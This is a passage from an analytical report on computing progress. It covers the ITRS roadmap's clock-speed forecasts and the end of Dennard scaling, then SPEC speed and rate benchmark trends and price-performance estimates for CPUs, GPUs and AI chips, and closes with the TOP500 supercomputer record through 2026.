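The roadmap's contributors openly treated it as both a forecast and a set of targets. Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in the process. Allan and colleagues described the document as a best current estimate of research needs and a challenge, because it set out what the industry would have to develop to keep following Moore's law. The committees marked the requirements with no known solution and called them red bricks. The clock speed of 28.8 gigahertz listed for 2016 was therefore partly an instruction to suppliers,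 and the industry's failure to reach it does not prove that the contributors expected it to succeed.

This defence is only partly convincing. The committees lowered the figures in 2007 because real clocks had slowed, which they would have had little reason to do if the figures had been pure targets. Engineers also made similar predictions elsewhere. The book chapter *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, written when the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 gigahertz, predicts 10 gigahertz within five years. That requires growth of 27 percent a year, almost the same rate as in the 2001 roadmap. Intel's public talk of a 10-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2002 is further evidence, though a company has commercial reasons to sound confident about its products.

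People outside the industry also treated the numbers as forecasts. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a chart of exponential growth in clock speed. Muehlhauser and Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* traced the chart's values for 2001 to 2016 to the 2002 ITRS update. That part of the chart was therefore the industry's own plan, and actual clock speeds fell far short of it. Kurzweil later acknowledged that the trend had broken in 2004. The mistake doesn't settle his broader claim, which is about how much computation a dollar buys.

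Dennard's remark about betting also helps explain the committees' behavior. For years they had erred in the other direction, forecasting slower progress than the industry achieved. In 1997 American planners expected the 130-nanometer generation in 2003. The 1999 edition moved it to 2002 and the 2000 update to 2001. When Kahng presented a forecast that memory chips would shrink more slowly after 2001, he noted that the roadmap had included the same forecast before. A contributor who had watched several predicted slowdowns fail to happen had some reason to doubt the next one. As Nickel pointed out, the rational bet also depends on payoffs as well as probabilities, and the payoffs were lopsided. A chipmaker that stopped investing while its rivals continued could lose its market, so it could be sensible to plan for growth that would probably not arrive.

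### The limit, the date and the successors

The 1997 edition of the industry's roadmap described a barrier at 100 nanometers, the 1999 edition predicted a "red brick wall" there in 2005, and the 2001 edition moved the wall up to as early as 2003. Clock speeds did stall between those two dates, but the wall was supposed to stop transistors from shrinking, and they kept shrinking past 100 nanometers. Engineers had worked since the mid-1990s on a replacement for the thin insulating layer that leaked electrons, and Intel brought one to market in 2007. Nobody found a comparable remedy for leakage through transistors that are switched off. A reader of the 2001 roadmap had no reliable way to tell which of the missing solutions would arrive in time.

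Pat Gelsinger of Intel gave a more specific warning that year, telling an audience of chip designers that, if trends continued, processors would soon give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. Intel was still talking about 10 gigahertz the following year. Gelsinger's warning and the clock table were both extrapolations, and they could not both come true, so some trend had to change. But the industry could still hope that new materials or cleverer circuits would allow clock speeds to keep rising.

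The replacements for Dennard scaling were easier to identify than the date it would end. In 1996 Kunle Olukotun and his colleagues at Stanford argued for putting several processors on one chip. By 2001 IBM was selling the dual-core POWER4, and graphics chips were becoming programmable around the same time. The ITRS included multicore chips in its 2001 model, three years before Intel dropped Tejas. It forecast that the number of cores would double with every generation and gave several reasons: designers could reuse a finished core, a chip with one faulty core might still be sold, and larger single cores were giving poor returns.

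They also expected large power savings. Two cores at half the clock speed and half the voltage do the same total work as one fast core, on a quarter of the power:

2 cores × 1/2 the clock speed × (1/2 the voltage)² = 1/4

If the voltage stays the same, the last factor becomes 1 and the saving disappears. Real chips fall in between. The 2001 case for multicore chips therefore depended on falling voltages, as the clock targets did, and the pace it implied was too fast. Starting from one core in 2000, doubling every generation would have given a desktop chip eight cores in 2007, but Intel's Core 2 Duo had two. The ITRS revised this part of the model in 2007 as well, with the number of cores doubling only every second generation and more transistors in each core.

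The 2001 ITRS chapter also forecast chips that would combine ordinary cores with specialized "helper engines" for graphics, encryption, networking and signal processing. It estimated that circuits built for a single task could be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors, and that the gap was growing. The chapter did not rank the helper engines, and it did not list neural networks, which later made graphics processors so important, among their uses.

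## Benchmark records: one program at a time and many at once

Individual programs kept getting faster after clock speeds stalled, but much more slowly than before. The total work a computer could do with many programs running at once grew faster than single-program speed, and until about 2015 it grew at least as fast as in the early 2000s. Nearly all the evidence for both findings comes from one family of benchmarks, whose scores also depend on compilers, memory and the kinds of machine manufacturers choose to test.

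### Speed scores and rate scores

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, is a nonprofit whose members include computer makers, software companies and universities. It publishes suites of real programs, which manufacturers run on their own machines and submit the results. The integer programs, which work mainly with whole numbers, include a compiler, a route planner and a chess engine. The floating-point programs, which work with fractions, include weather models and simulations of molecules.

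A speed score measures how quickly a machine finishes one copy of each program:

speed ratio = time on a reference machine / time on the tested machine

In the 2017 suite, the reference machine is an old Sun server that took 1,775 seconds to run one of the tests, an interpreter for the Perl programming language. A machine that finishes in 354 seconds scores about 5. A rate score measures throughput. The tester runs many copies at once and calculates:

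rate ratio = number of copies × time on the reference machine / time on the tested machine

The reference machine ran one copy of the rate version in 1,592 seconds, so a machine that runs eight copies in 542 seconds scores about 23.5.

The rate score rises somewhat less than in proportion to the number of cores, because the copies compete for memory. In SPEC's published results for its 2026 suite, a server with a 32-core chip scored 1.00 on integer programs with one copy running and 25.3 with 32 copies, or 79 percent of the ideal 32-fold gain.

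SPEC combines the ratios for all the programs in a suite by taking their geometric mean. This stops a single long program from dominating the score, but in a suite of twelve programs, a 16-fold gain on one still raises the score by 26 percent (16^(1/12) = 1.26) even if the other eleven don't change.

### The single-thread record

The National Research Council committee charted speed scores from the mid-1980s on and found that both integer and floating-point performance grew by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004, then more slowly. The committee considered whether the slowdown was an anomaly, but concluded from manufacturers' plans and private conversations that single-thread performance had entered a period of modest gains.

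Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, collected 5,052 integer benchmark results for 715 processor models and drew a line by eye through the results for mainstream models. Performance on that line rose 28-fold from 1996 to 2004, or 52 percent a year, but only 4.6-fold over the next eight years, or 21 percent a year. Growth in floating-point performance fell from 64 percent a year to the same 21 percent.

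Single-threaded performance was hard to isolate because some compilers automatically split parts of a program among several cores, which SPEC allows in speed runs if the tester discloses it. One program in the 2006 suite, which simulates a quantum computer, gained a great deal from this. Discarding every result that used this feature would have left none for Intel's Core i3, i5 and i7 chips, so Preshing instead excluded the six programs that seemed to benefit most and averaged the rest. Including all the programs raised most scores on the 2006 suite, some by as much as 25 percent, but hardly changed the overall trend.

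Two chips on Preshing's line show that clock speed had become a misleading measure of performance. A Pentium 4 from February 2004 ran at 3.2 gigahertz and scored 8.1, while a budget Pentium from June 2011 ran at 2.9 gigahertz and scored 31.7. The newer chip was 3.9 times as fast despite its slightly slower clock, so it did about 4.3 times as much work per cycle, partly because of better compilers and memory.

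In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) used regressions on speed scores for Intel desktop processors to estimate how fast performance grew. Integer performance grew by about 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, by 33 to 34 percent from the end of 2000 through 2004, and by 17 percent from 2005 to 2016. Floating-point performance grew by 64 percent, 33 to 34 percent, and 25 percent a year over the same periods.

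Hennessy and Patterson gave the lowest estimate of growth, about 50 percent a year from 1986 to around 2002. They wrote that improvement had slowed to a few percent a year by the late 2010s.

| Estimate | Earlier annual growth | Later annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, both kinds of program | Over 50% until about 2004 | Slower, no figure given |
| Preshing, integer | 52%, 1996–2004 | 21%, 2004–2012 |
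| Preshing, floating point | 64% until 2004 | 21%, 2004–2012 |
| Flamm, integer | 58%, 1995–2000; 33–34%, 2000–2004 | 17%, 2005–2016 |
| Flamm, floating point | 64%, 1995–2000; 33–34%, 2000–2004 | 25%, 2005–2016 |
| Hennessy and Patterson, integer | About 50%, 1986–2002 | A few percent by the late 2010s |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates for the years before 2004 are closer than they look. Growth of 58 percent a year for five years and then 33 percent for four averages 46 percent a year, not far below the figures of 50 percent or more. The estimates differ on when growth slowed. In Flamm's, the larger drop came around 2000, while clock speeds were still rising quickly. One plausible reason is that the Pentium 4, which Intel introduced in 2000, reached its high clock speeds with a long pipeline and so did less work per cycle.

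Flamm estimated growth separately for the suites of 1995, 2000 and 2006, so each large change in the growth rate coincides with a change of test. Within the 2000 suite, growth slowed by less than a percentage point after 2004. SPEC updates the programs to match what people run, and newer programs tend to need more memory, so part of each drop could come from harder tests, but probably not most of it. Preshing put all the suites on one scale and still found a large slowdown, and the physics of heat is an independent reason to expect one.

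Growth in single-thread performance after 2004 depends on the manufacturer. Preshing began the project because estimates from the industry conflicted. Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted growth of 19 percent a year and then put the actual figure closer to 5 percent, while a chart by Chuck Moore of AMD suggested that single-thread performance had recently started to fall. Preshing found that Intel's chips accounted for most of the progress since 2004. AMD was openly designing for programs with many threads at the time. Buyers could choose the faster chips, so the higher figure describes the available performance better than an average across manufacturers would.

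The remaining difference is mostly due to the periods covered. Preshing's data end in early 2012 and Flamm's in 2016, and Flamm found almost no further slowdown after 2012. Hennessy and Patterson were describing the following years, when Intel was struggling to reach its next manufacturing generation. Flamm reports that the time between Intel's generations was approaching five years, after staying at about two years for two decades. A drop to a few percent in those years is consistent with growth of 17 to 21 percent in the decade before.

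### How a slowdown adds up

Suppose performance had been growing by 50 percent a year and growth then fell to 20 percent, close to Preshing's estimate. After ten years:

at the old rate: 1.5^10 = 58 times the starting level

at the new rate: 1.2^10 = 6.2 times the starting level

Programs would then run about nine times slower than if the old trend had continued, without a sudden drop in any year. Progress that once took ten years would take 22 at the new rate.

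The shortfall depends heavily on the old and new growth rates used. With Flamm's integer figures for the late 1990s and for 2005 to 2016, it is a factor of about 20 after ten years. If the old rate is instead Flamm's figure for 2000 to 2004, the factor drops to about 3.6. In each of these slowdowns, the growth rate fell without a sudden change in the level of performance.

### One job against many

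In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, the Cambridge economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) compared speed and rate scores over the same period. They wanted to know whether slower progress in computing could explain the productivity slowdown that began in many countries in the mid-2000s. Most of their study is about the cost of computation, but they first estimated how fast performance had grown.

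The results come from SPEC's 2000, 2006 and 2017 suites. Within each of the four kinds of score, results were averaged for machines with the same processor, date, clock speed, number of chips and number of cores. Removing outliers, many of which were systems with hundreds of chips, left about 25,500 averaged scores across the four kinds.

Coyle and Hampton joined the 2006 and 2017 suites using machines tested on both, with conversion factors from *The SPEC Benchmarks*, a web page by Robert Munafo. For example, one Cisco server had an integer speed score of 83 on the 2006 suite and 9.86 on the 2017 suite, so they multiplied every 2017 integer speed score by 83/9.86, or about 8.4.

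They then fitted this equation to each kind of score:

log10(performance) = a + b × year + c × (years since 2005) + d × (years since 2015)

The last two terms are zero before their starting dates. The result is a line of three straight pieces on a logarithmic chart, which can bend only at the start of 2005 and the start of 2015. Growth is b before 2005, b + c in the next decade, and b + c + d after that. For integer speed, b is 0.125 and c is −0.055, so growth from 2005 to 2015 was 0.070 in logarithms, and 10^0.070 is 1.17, or 17 percent a year. The same conversion gives these annual rates for all four scores:

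| Score | About 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | After 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer speed | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| Floating-point speed | 36% | 25% | 14% |
| Integer rate | 32% | 42% | 20% |
| Floating-point rate | 22% | 39% | 19% |

Growth in speed scores slowed after 2005 and again after 2015. Coyle and Hampton describe the rate scores as improving at about the same pace as before until around 2015, but by their coefficients, growth in both rate scores increased after 2005 by a statistically significant amount. Integer throughput grew by 42 percent a year, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law, as one would expect if manufacturers used most of their new transistors for extra cores.

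At these rates, integer speed increases by a factor of 5 from 2005 to 2015, and integer throughput by a factor of 33. The speed figures also closely match Flamm's, at 33 percent before 2005 and 17 percent afterwards. The match suggests the calculations are sound, but it is not independent confirmation because both studies use SPEC's database.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Whether throughput kept growing at its old pace depends on how far back the comparison goes. Coyle and Hampton's data begin around 2000, after the fastest growth had ended. When desktop processors had only one core, throughput per chip could not grow faster than single-thread speed for long, so Flamm's 58 percent a year for the late 1990s is a reasonable figure for both. Growth of 42 percent a year is a slowdown from that rate, though a much milder one than in single-thread speed. After ten years, it leaves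 throughput at about a third of what the older rate would have produced.

Coyle and Hampton chose the break years in advance. They picked 2005 because Dennard scaling had ended around 2004, and 2015 because it made the periods roughly equal in length. The regression can measure how growth differed between those periods, but it can't show that the change happened in 2005 or 2015. If throughput growth began to slow in 2012, for example, the fitted line would spread that change over the second and third periods. They tried other break years only for their price estimates, and doing so shifted the timing of the slowdown.

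The break years also fall close to the dates when SPEC changed its suites, in 2006 and 2017. A poor conversion factor would shift all the later scores up or down together, and the regression would partly treat this as a change in growth. SPEC itself warns that no formula converts scores from one suite to another. Jones (2025), in *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance*, offers a check on the later link. Jones compared 780 systems with integer scores on both the 2006 and 2017 suites and fitted this relationship:

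2017 score = 0.15 × (2006 score)^0.94

For the Cisco server, the formula gives 9.55, while the actual score is 9.86. Because the exponent is slightly below 1, a tenfold gain on the older suite corresponds to an 8.7-fold gain on the newer one. Correcting for this would change the 9 percent growth in integer speed after 2015 by less than a percentage point. The link between the 2000 and 2006 suites has no similar check, and the apparent speedup in rate scores after 2005 depends on that link.

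Machine size is a bigger problem for the rate scores. The regression includes the date but not the number of chips, so a change in the mix of machines that manufacturers test can look like a change in technology. The first results SPEC (2017) published for its 2017 suite include integer rates of 23.5 for a desktop with one 4-core chip, 164 for a server with two chips, and 1,180 for a machine with 16 chips, a 50-fold range within a few months. The date explains about 94 percent of the variation in Coyle and Hampton's speed scores but only 75 percent in their rate scores.

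Most of the machines are servers. SPEC (2026) describes its newest suite as "primarily for servers", although it also suits laptops and phones. Only 87 of the 9,161 integer results that Jones collected for 2017 to 2024 come from processor families sold mainly for personal computers, such as Intel's Core and AMD's Ryzen. Server chips have many more cores than most laptop chips, so the growth in rate scores probably overstates what an ordinary buyer gained.

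A rate run also requires plenty of independent work. The copies don't exchange data or wait for one another, and the tester can run however many give the best score. This is a fair model of a data center that serves thousands of separate customers. The score is of little use for predicting how long one large calculation will take, because a single program often has parts that cannot run in parallel.

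### Was there a jump?

Coyle and Hampton's regression cannot detect a discontinuity, because the pieces of its line have to join. But the most that the first dual-core chips could have added is easy to work out. A second identical core at the same clock speed at most doubles throughput. With earlier growth of 32 percent a year, a doubling is worth:

ln(2) / ln(1.32) = 2.5 years of progress

Intel's first dual-core chip had a clock about 16 percent slower than the fastest Pentium 4's, so its two similar cores could do about 1.7 times the work, equal to 1.9 years of progress at the trend rate. AI Impacts requires a jump of ten years' progress for even a moderate discontinuity, and the new chip would have needed about 16 times the throughput that the trend predicted to meet that standard. Later multicore chips added cores over several generations, so their gains appear as gradual growth.

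### Both records up to 2026

Throughput in large servers has kept growing quickly. In the 2017 suite's first results, a server with two Intel chips and 44 cores scored 149 on floating-point rate. In the third quarter of 2025, SPEC (2025) listed a server with two AMD chips and 288 cores at 2,120. That is a 14-fold gain in about eight years, or 38 percent a year, twice the rate Coyle and Hampton found for the years after 2015.

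The comparison doesn't contradict their estimate, because it follows large two-chip servers, whereas they fitted a line through all the results manufacturers submitted, and their data end in the early 2020s. It also holds the number of chips constant but not price or power. The growth rate also depends on the starting point. According to WikiChip, a single Intel chip of the next generation scored 141 on integer rate, while the first servers scored about 82 per chip. If floating-point performance improved as much in that generation, starting the comparison there would reduce growth to about 30 percent a year.

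Most of the 14-fold gain came from adding cores. The newer server has 6.5 times as many, and each one does about 2.2 times as much work when all cores are busy. Throughput per core grew by about 10 percent a year, close to Coyle and Hampton's 9 percent for integer speed.

A new generation of chips can raise throughput by adding cores, without making each core faster. On SPEC's 2026 suite, a server with two of AMD's 96-core EPYC 9654 chips scored 655 on integer rate, and one with two 192-core chips from the next generation scored 1,270. The number of cores doubled while the score rose by a factor of 1.94, so each core did slightly less. AMD had used smaller cores to fit more of them on the chip.

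Differences of 10 or 20 percent between individual results mean little. In the same set of results, two servers, each with two EPYC 9655 processors, scored 646 and 820 on floating-point rate. Manufacturers choose the memory, compiler and power settings, any of which can affect the score.

Speed scores have risen too, but more slowly. Jones fitted a straight line to the integer results from 2017 to 2024 and found that scores rose by about 0.003 points a day, or 1.1 points a year. Good servers scored about 9 early in that period, so this was initially a gain of about 12 percent a year. At a score of 16, the same yearly increase is a gain of 7 percent.

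In Jones's fitted model, doubling a system's memory bandwidth (the amount of data it can fetch per second) raises its score by 65 percent, while doubling its clock speed raises it by only 15 percent. The clock speed result fits the rest of the record. The memory result is harder to interpret because Jones grouped several generations of chips into one family. Newer generations have both faster memory and better cores, so some of the estimated effect of memory may come from the cores.

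Speed runs on the 2017 suite may use many threads, but extra cores helped integer programs very little, so the integer scores are still useful as a record of single-thread performance. In SPEC's first results, a machine with 384 cores scored 5.31 on integer speed, and one with 44 similar cores scored 5.80. In a July 2026 result (SPEC, 2026), a server took 163 seconds to run the route planner with 128 threads, and 155 seconds with one thread and settings tuned for that program.

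This record is now ending, as SPEC retired the 2017 suite on November 17, 2026. The replacement suite has more parallel programs in its integer speed tests, and the reference machine's speed scores come from runs with 32 threads. A speed score on the new suite therefore measures how fast a whole machine completes one job, which is useful to buyers but doesn't isolate the performance of a single thread.

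A SPEC rate run with one copy is now the closest equivalent to the old single-thread measure, since each copy must use one thread. Few manufacturers publish such results. In May 2026, an Nvidia desktop machine scored 5.97 on integer programs in a one-copy run, and a small PC with an AMD laptop chip scored 5.00. Both scores are relative to one core of a 2019 server chip that was not among the fastest of its time, so they don't give a growth rate.

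The gap between running one program and running many at once has widened greatly since 2004. In that year, a server with two single-core processors could do at most twice as much work as one of those processors alone. The two-chip AMD server that scored 1,270 does about 213 times as much work as the Nvidia machine running one copy. The AMD server has 384 cores, and work that divides into hundreds of independent tasks can use nearly all of them.

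A single job gains much less, even when programmers have written it to run in parallel. On the 2026 floating-point speed tests, a server with 32 AMD cores scored 9.19 and one with 384 scored 17.9, so twelve times as many cores finished each job in roughly half the time.

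## What a dollar of computing bought, and how much was bought

Benchmark scores measure a machine's speed, but not its price or how many machines people buy. A chip with twice the throughput at twice the price delivers no more computation per dollar, and total computing power can keep growing while chips improve slowly, because buyers can install more of them. After the mid-2000s a dollar still bought more computation every year, though on most measures the gains were smaller than around 2000. In AI, spending grew so fast that the slowdown was hard to see in total computing power.

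### An uneven trend before clocks stalled

Price-performance is the computation that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation:

price-performance = computations per second / price in constant dollars

In 2001, the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much computing a dollar bought on machines spanning a century and a half. He compared them by converting their speeds into standard operations, a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports his results. The amount of computing a dollar bought grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940, but growth was below 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80 percent from 1980 on. Over ten years, growth of 80 percent a year multiplies what a dollar buys by about 360, compared with about 14 at 30 percent.

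Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found a similar pattern in 2008 using a different set of prices. In their data, price-performance grew more slowly in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up until it was rising tenfold every 3.5 years. Computing price-performance had therefore already gone through a long period of slower growth while Dennard scaling still held. A slowdown after 2004 also looks worse compared with the 80 percent growth rate of the preceding decades than with the 55 percent rate for the whole period since 1940.

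### Why estimates for the years after 2004 conflict

Ten years after clock speeds stalled, Muehlhauser and Rieber found that computations per dollar, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), were still growing exponentially. AI Impacts calculated from their data that MIPS per dollar rose by 77 percent a year from 2000 to 2014, close to Nordhaus's figure for the 1980s and 1990s.

Three years later, AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found much slower growth. For the cheapest hardware, floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) per dollar were on course to take 10 to 16 years to grow tenfold, or only 15 to 26 percent a year. A second dataset, from the benchmarking company Passmark, gave 21 percent.

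The estimates conflict partly because they cover different periods. Muehlhauser and Rieber's average includes the last years of rapidly rising clock speeds, and AI Impacts noticed that their series seemed to fall sharply near its end. The 2017 estimate rests mainly on data from 2011 onward, which show no sign of slowing in those years but could not reveal an earlier slowdown.

The hardware also differs. Muehlhauser and Rieber appear to have used only ordinary processors, while AI Impacts followed GPUs because they had become the cheapest source of computation. Moving a suitable job from an ordinary processor to a GPU brought a large one-time gain, which a trend fitted to only one of the two leaves out.

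Even for a single set of chips, the trend depends on the kind of arithmetic. The 2017 estimate uses single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits. In double precision, which uses 64, the same GPUs' performance per dollar did not improve for five years and then fell markedly. AI Impacts guessed that manufacturers were sacrificing double precision, which most GPU customers did not need, to improve single precision.

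None of these datasets is very clean. AI Impacts looked for mistakes when its calculations gave unbelievable answers, and warned that this method tends to miss errors that produce believable ones. Its peak performance figures came from manufacturers' specifications, which overstate real speed, but the trend is still sound if they overstate it by a constant factor.

### One method across three periods

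Coyle and Hampton avoid some of these problems because they apply the same method before and after the stall. They matched SPEC scores to the release prices of chips and fitted the same kind of three-piece line that they had used for performance. Performance per dollar grew at these annual rates:

| Measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer speed | 29% | 15% | 6% |
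| Floating-point speed | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Integer rate | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Floating-point rate | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| GPUs, single precision | – | 39% (from 2006) | 21% |

In the paper's regression, growth in performance per dollar slowed by a statistically significant amount after 2005 on every score except integer speed. This contradicts the abstract, which says that the fall in computing costs has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier". The slowdown was largest in throughput, the measure that multicore chips were supposed to help. The early figures are imprecise because only 200 to 300 results for each score had a matching price. For integer throughput, the 95 percent range for 2000 to 2005 is 59 to 103 percent a year, but even the lower end is about twice the later rate.

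Integer throughput in the benchmark record grew by 42 percent a year from 2005 to 2015, while throughput per dollar grew by 29 percent. Together, these figures imply that prices rose by about 10 percent a year, so customers were paying for part of the improvement. This estimate is rough because the sample with prices is much smaller than the one without.

The negative figure for floating-point speed after 2015 means that this kind of computation became more expensive. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users raised prices, and that the pandemic's chip shortages may have raised them further.

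Improvement in GPUs slowed too, but it still averaged about 21 percent a year after 2015, compared with 3 percent for ordinary processors. How fast computing as a whole got cheaper depends on how much of it had moved to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no data on that, so they tried several assumptions. If GPUs did 1 percent of the work in 2006 and their share grew by 10 percent a year, overall price-performance improved by 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. If their share grew by 30 percent a year, so that they did half the work by the end, overall price-performance improved by 21 percent a year.

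Many customers rent computing instead of buying chips. Coyle and Hampton tracked British prices for two popular types of machine in Amazon's cloud service, adjusted for hardware speed. Prices fell most steeply around late 2013, when a competitor entered the market, and declined more slowly from the mid-2010s. Competition can therefore lower prices abruptly without any change in the technology. Rental prices were also a poor guide to the cost of chips. AI Impacts estimated that in 2015 the same computation cost about a hundred times as much in the cloud as from other sources.

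### The dispute over Intel's prices

Economists have argued in most detail about the prices of Intel's processors, which matter for estimates of productivity. Flamm reports that the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index for microprocessors fell by about 50 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. The decline slowed to 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2007, 11 percent from 2007 to 2011, and 3 percent from 2011 to early 2015, when the bureau stopped publishing the index. The index tries to hold quality constant, so a dollar buys twice as much after a 50 percent fall and about 3 percent more after a 3 percent fall.

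Cheaper transistors alone should have cut prices faster than that. Flamm starts from this identity:

cost per transistor = cost of processing an area of silicon × area per transistor

For decades the cost of making a given area of silicon barely changed, while the area per transistor halved with each manufacturing generation. This lowers the cost of a transistor by 21 percent a year if a new generation arrives every three years, and by 29 percent if it arrives every two. Chip prices, adjusted for performance, fell faster than this in the 1990s because chips were also getting much quicker. When clock speeds stalled, that extra decline should have shrunk, but the saving from smaller transistors should have stayed the same. Data Intel gave its shareholders suggest this saving shrank too. From the 130- to the 22-nanometer generation, the area per transistor fell by an average of 38 percent per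 generation instead of 50.

Flamm built two price indexes from the price lists that Intel published every month or two. One, which tracks each model's price from list to list, fell by more than 60 percent a year in the late 1990s and by less than 10 percent a year after 2009. This kind of index can miss real progress. If Intel keeps an old chip at $300 and launches a better one at $300, a dollar buys more computing than before, but no model's price has changed.

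To compare different models, Flamm also used a hedonic index, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature:

log(price) = constant + value of the chip's features + effect of the date

The features include clock speed, cores, memory bandwidth and power consumption. The effect of the date is then the change in price for a chip with the same features. This index also provided evidence of a marked slowdown.

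Another study of Intel's prices concluded instead that quality-adjusted prices had kept falling as fast as ever. Flamm thinks the most likely cause is that its regression left out some of the chips' features. Suppose that in any given year a chip that is 10 percent faster costs 20 percent more, but half of the extra price is for a larger memory cache that the faster chips also have. The next year, every chip is 10 percent faster, with the same cache and at the same price. A regression that includes speed but not the cache would attribute the full 20 percent to speed and show quality-adjusted prices falling 17 percent, when they actually fell 9 percent.

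Using a benchmark score to represent everything that matters about a chip does not avoid the problem. Flamm found that a few features explain 99 percent of the variation in such scores, but the importance of each feature varies widely from one benchmark to another. Features can also change what a chip costs to make, and hence its price, by more than they change its score.

Flamm's approach also has a weakness, because many features change at once when Intel launches a new design and the regression cannot separate their effects. He argues that this doesn't bias the estimated effect of the date as long as the features don't perfectly predict the date, which can be checked. Evidence from outside Intel also favors a slowdown. Memory chip prices in the mid-2010s were falling at half their earlier rate or less. For chips that other companies manufacture under contract, the annual fall in the price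 of finished silicon shrank from 16 percent in 2005 to 8 percent in 2010. Intel's pricing policy cannot explain either change, so a substantial slowdown is more likely, though its exact size for Intel's chips remains uncertain.

### AI chips since 2023

The most recent figures, for AI chips, show much faster progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, divided the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent.

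Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores the same as one that does 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so halving the precision does not by itself raise a chip's score. The measure still counts the fast low-precision circuits that neural networks use. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only 32-bit arithmetic to compare old and new hardware consistently, and therefore leaves out the faster low-precision arithmetic of newer chips.

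The choice of measure makes a large difference over longer periods. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance by Epoch AI's measure. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, or 49 percent a year for nine years. Coyle and Hampton's 32-bit figure for GPUs after 2015 is less than half that rate.

Growth since 2023 has come in spurts. Performance per dollar rose at only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then at a rate of about 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Whether this was a discontinuity depends on the baseline. Against the average growth of 49 percent, a year in which performance per dollar doubles is only 0.7 years ahead of the trend:

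ln(2 / 1.49) / ln(1.49) = 0.7

With the flat period as the baseline, the same calculation gives ln(2 / 1.06) / ln(1.06), or 10.9 years, just enough to count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. The smaller figure is more sensible, because six quarters between two product launches are too short to establish a trend. But someone who extrapolated from those six quarters in mid-2024 would have been badly surprised.

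By the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, while Nvidia's GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much. Part of the TPU's apparent advantage comes from a difference in how the chips were priced. Google did not sell its chips at the time, so Epoch AI used what Google paid to have them made, whereas the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's profit margin.

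### Supercomputers slowed in two steps

The record of supercomputers shows how much computing large institutions bought. Since 1993 the TOP500 project has published a list, twice a year, of the 500 fastest systems it knows of. It ranks them on Linpack, a benchmark in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations. *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2018), by one of the project's founders, charts the first 25 years. Over that period, the combined speed of all 500 systems rose about a millionfold, from 1.17 trillion operations a second to 1.21 quintillion.

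The chart shows growth in the speed of the smallest system on the list slowing in June 2008, and growth in the combined speed of all the systems slowing in June 2013. According to Fulton (2020), in *Top500*, the combined speed had been growing by a factor of about 1.8 a year, fast enough to multiply by a thousand in 11 years. After June 2013 the factor was about 1.4, at which rate a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. Ten years of growth at the slower rate leaves the combined speed at about one twelfth of what the old rate would have produced.

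Strohmaier attributes the five-year gap between the two breaks to large and small customers reacting differently to the end of Dennard scaling. The Next Platform, a website about high-end computing, reported this explanation in 2019. Companies own most of the systems near the bottom of the list, and they watch price-performance closely. When new machines offered less improvement than these companies were used to, they put off buying or bought less powerful ones.

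National laboratories own most of the largest systems, and their yearly budgets are fairly stable. When the available machines disappointed them, they saved for another year or two and bought a bigger one. The list's combined speed depends mostly on these large systems, so it kept to its earlier trend for five more years. In those years the average age of a system on the list rose from under 8 months to more than 15, and a few machines at the top accounted for a growing share of the total speed.

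By 2013 the laboratories could not keep waiting longer between purchases. Old machines fall behind in memory, storage and internal connections as well as in speed, and researchers need those too. The Next Platform added that many large systems were adopting GPUs and similar chips in the same years, which probably made up part of the shortfall in performance. It considered this a one-time gain, since the clock speeds of those chips aren't rising either.

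The explanation fits the order of events, but there are others. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, wrote that the slowdown had no definitive cause. Some observers had blamed the recession that began in 2007 for the break at the bottom of the list, but growth did not recover with the economy. Fulton reported that Strohmaier himself pointed in 2020 to a downturn in 2013 that led research institutions to postpone replacing their machines. A downturn could explain when the second break came, but not why the slower growth lasted. The first break also came four years after clock speeds stalled. Multicore chips may have made up for this for a while, since Linpack divides well among many cores.

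The dates also depend on the baseline. When The Next Platform compared the list with a Moore's law line, the smallest system on the list fell below the line only in June 2014. It had grown faster than Moore's law before 2008, so it could slow for years before falling behind.

The total can also hide whether the chips are improving, because a laboratory that buys twice as many chips doubles its speed on Linpack even if each chip is no faster. In 2015 Strohmaier argued that the list showed no slowdown in Moore's law. The Next Platform responded that one has to look at performance per processor socket instead of the trend line.

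### The latest list and the move to AI clusters

LineShine, a system in Shenzhen, has led the list since June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops. It has 13.8 million cores and no GPUs or other accelerators, according to the Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). The cores run at 1.55 gigahertz, about 40 percent of the clock speed of the fastest Pentium 4 in 2005.

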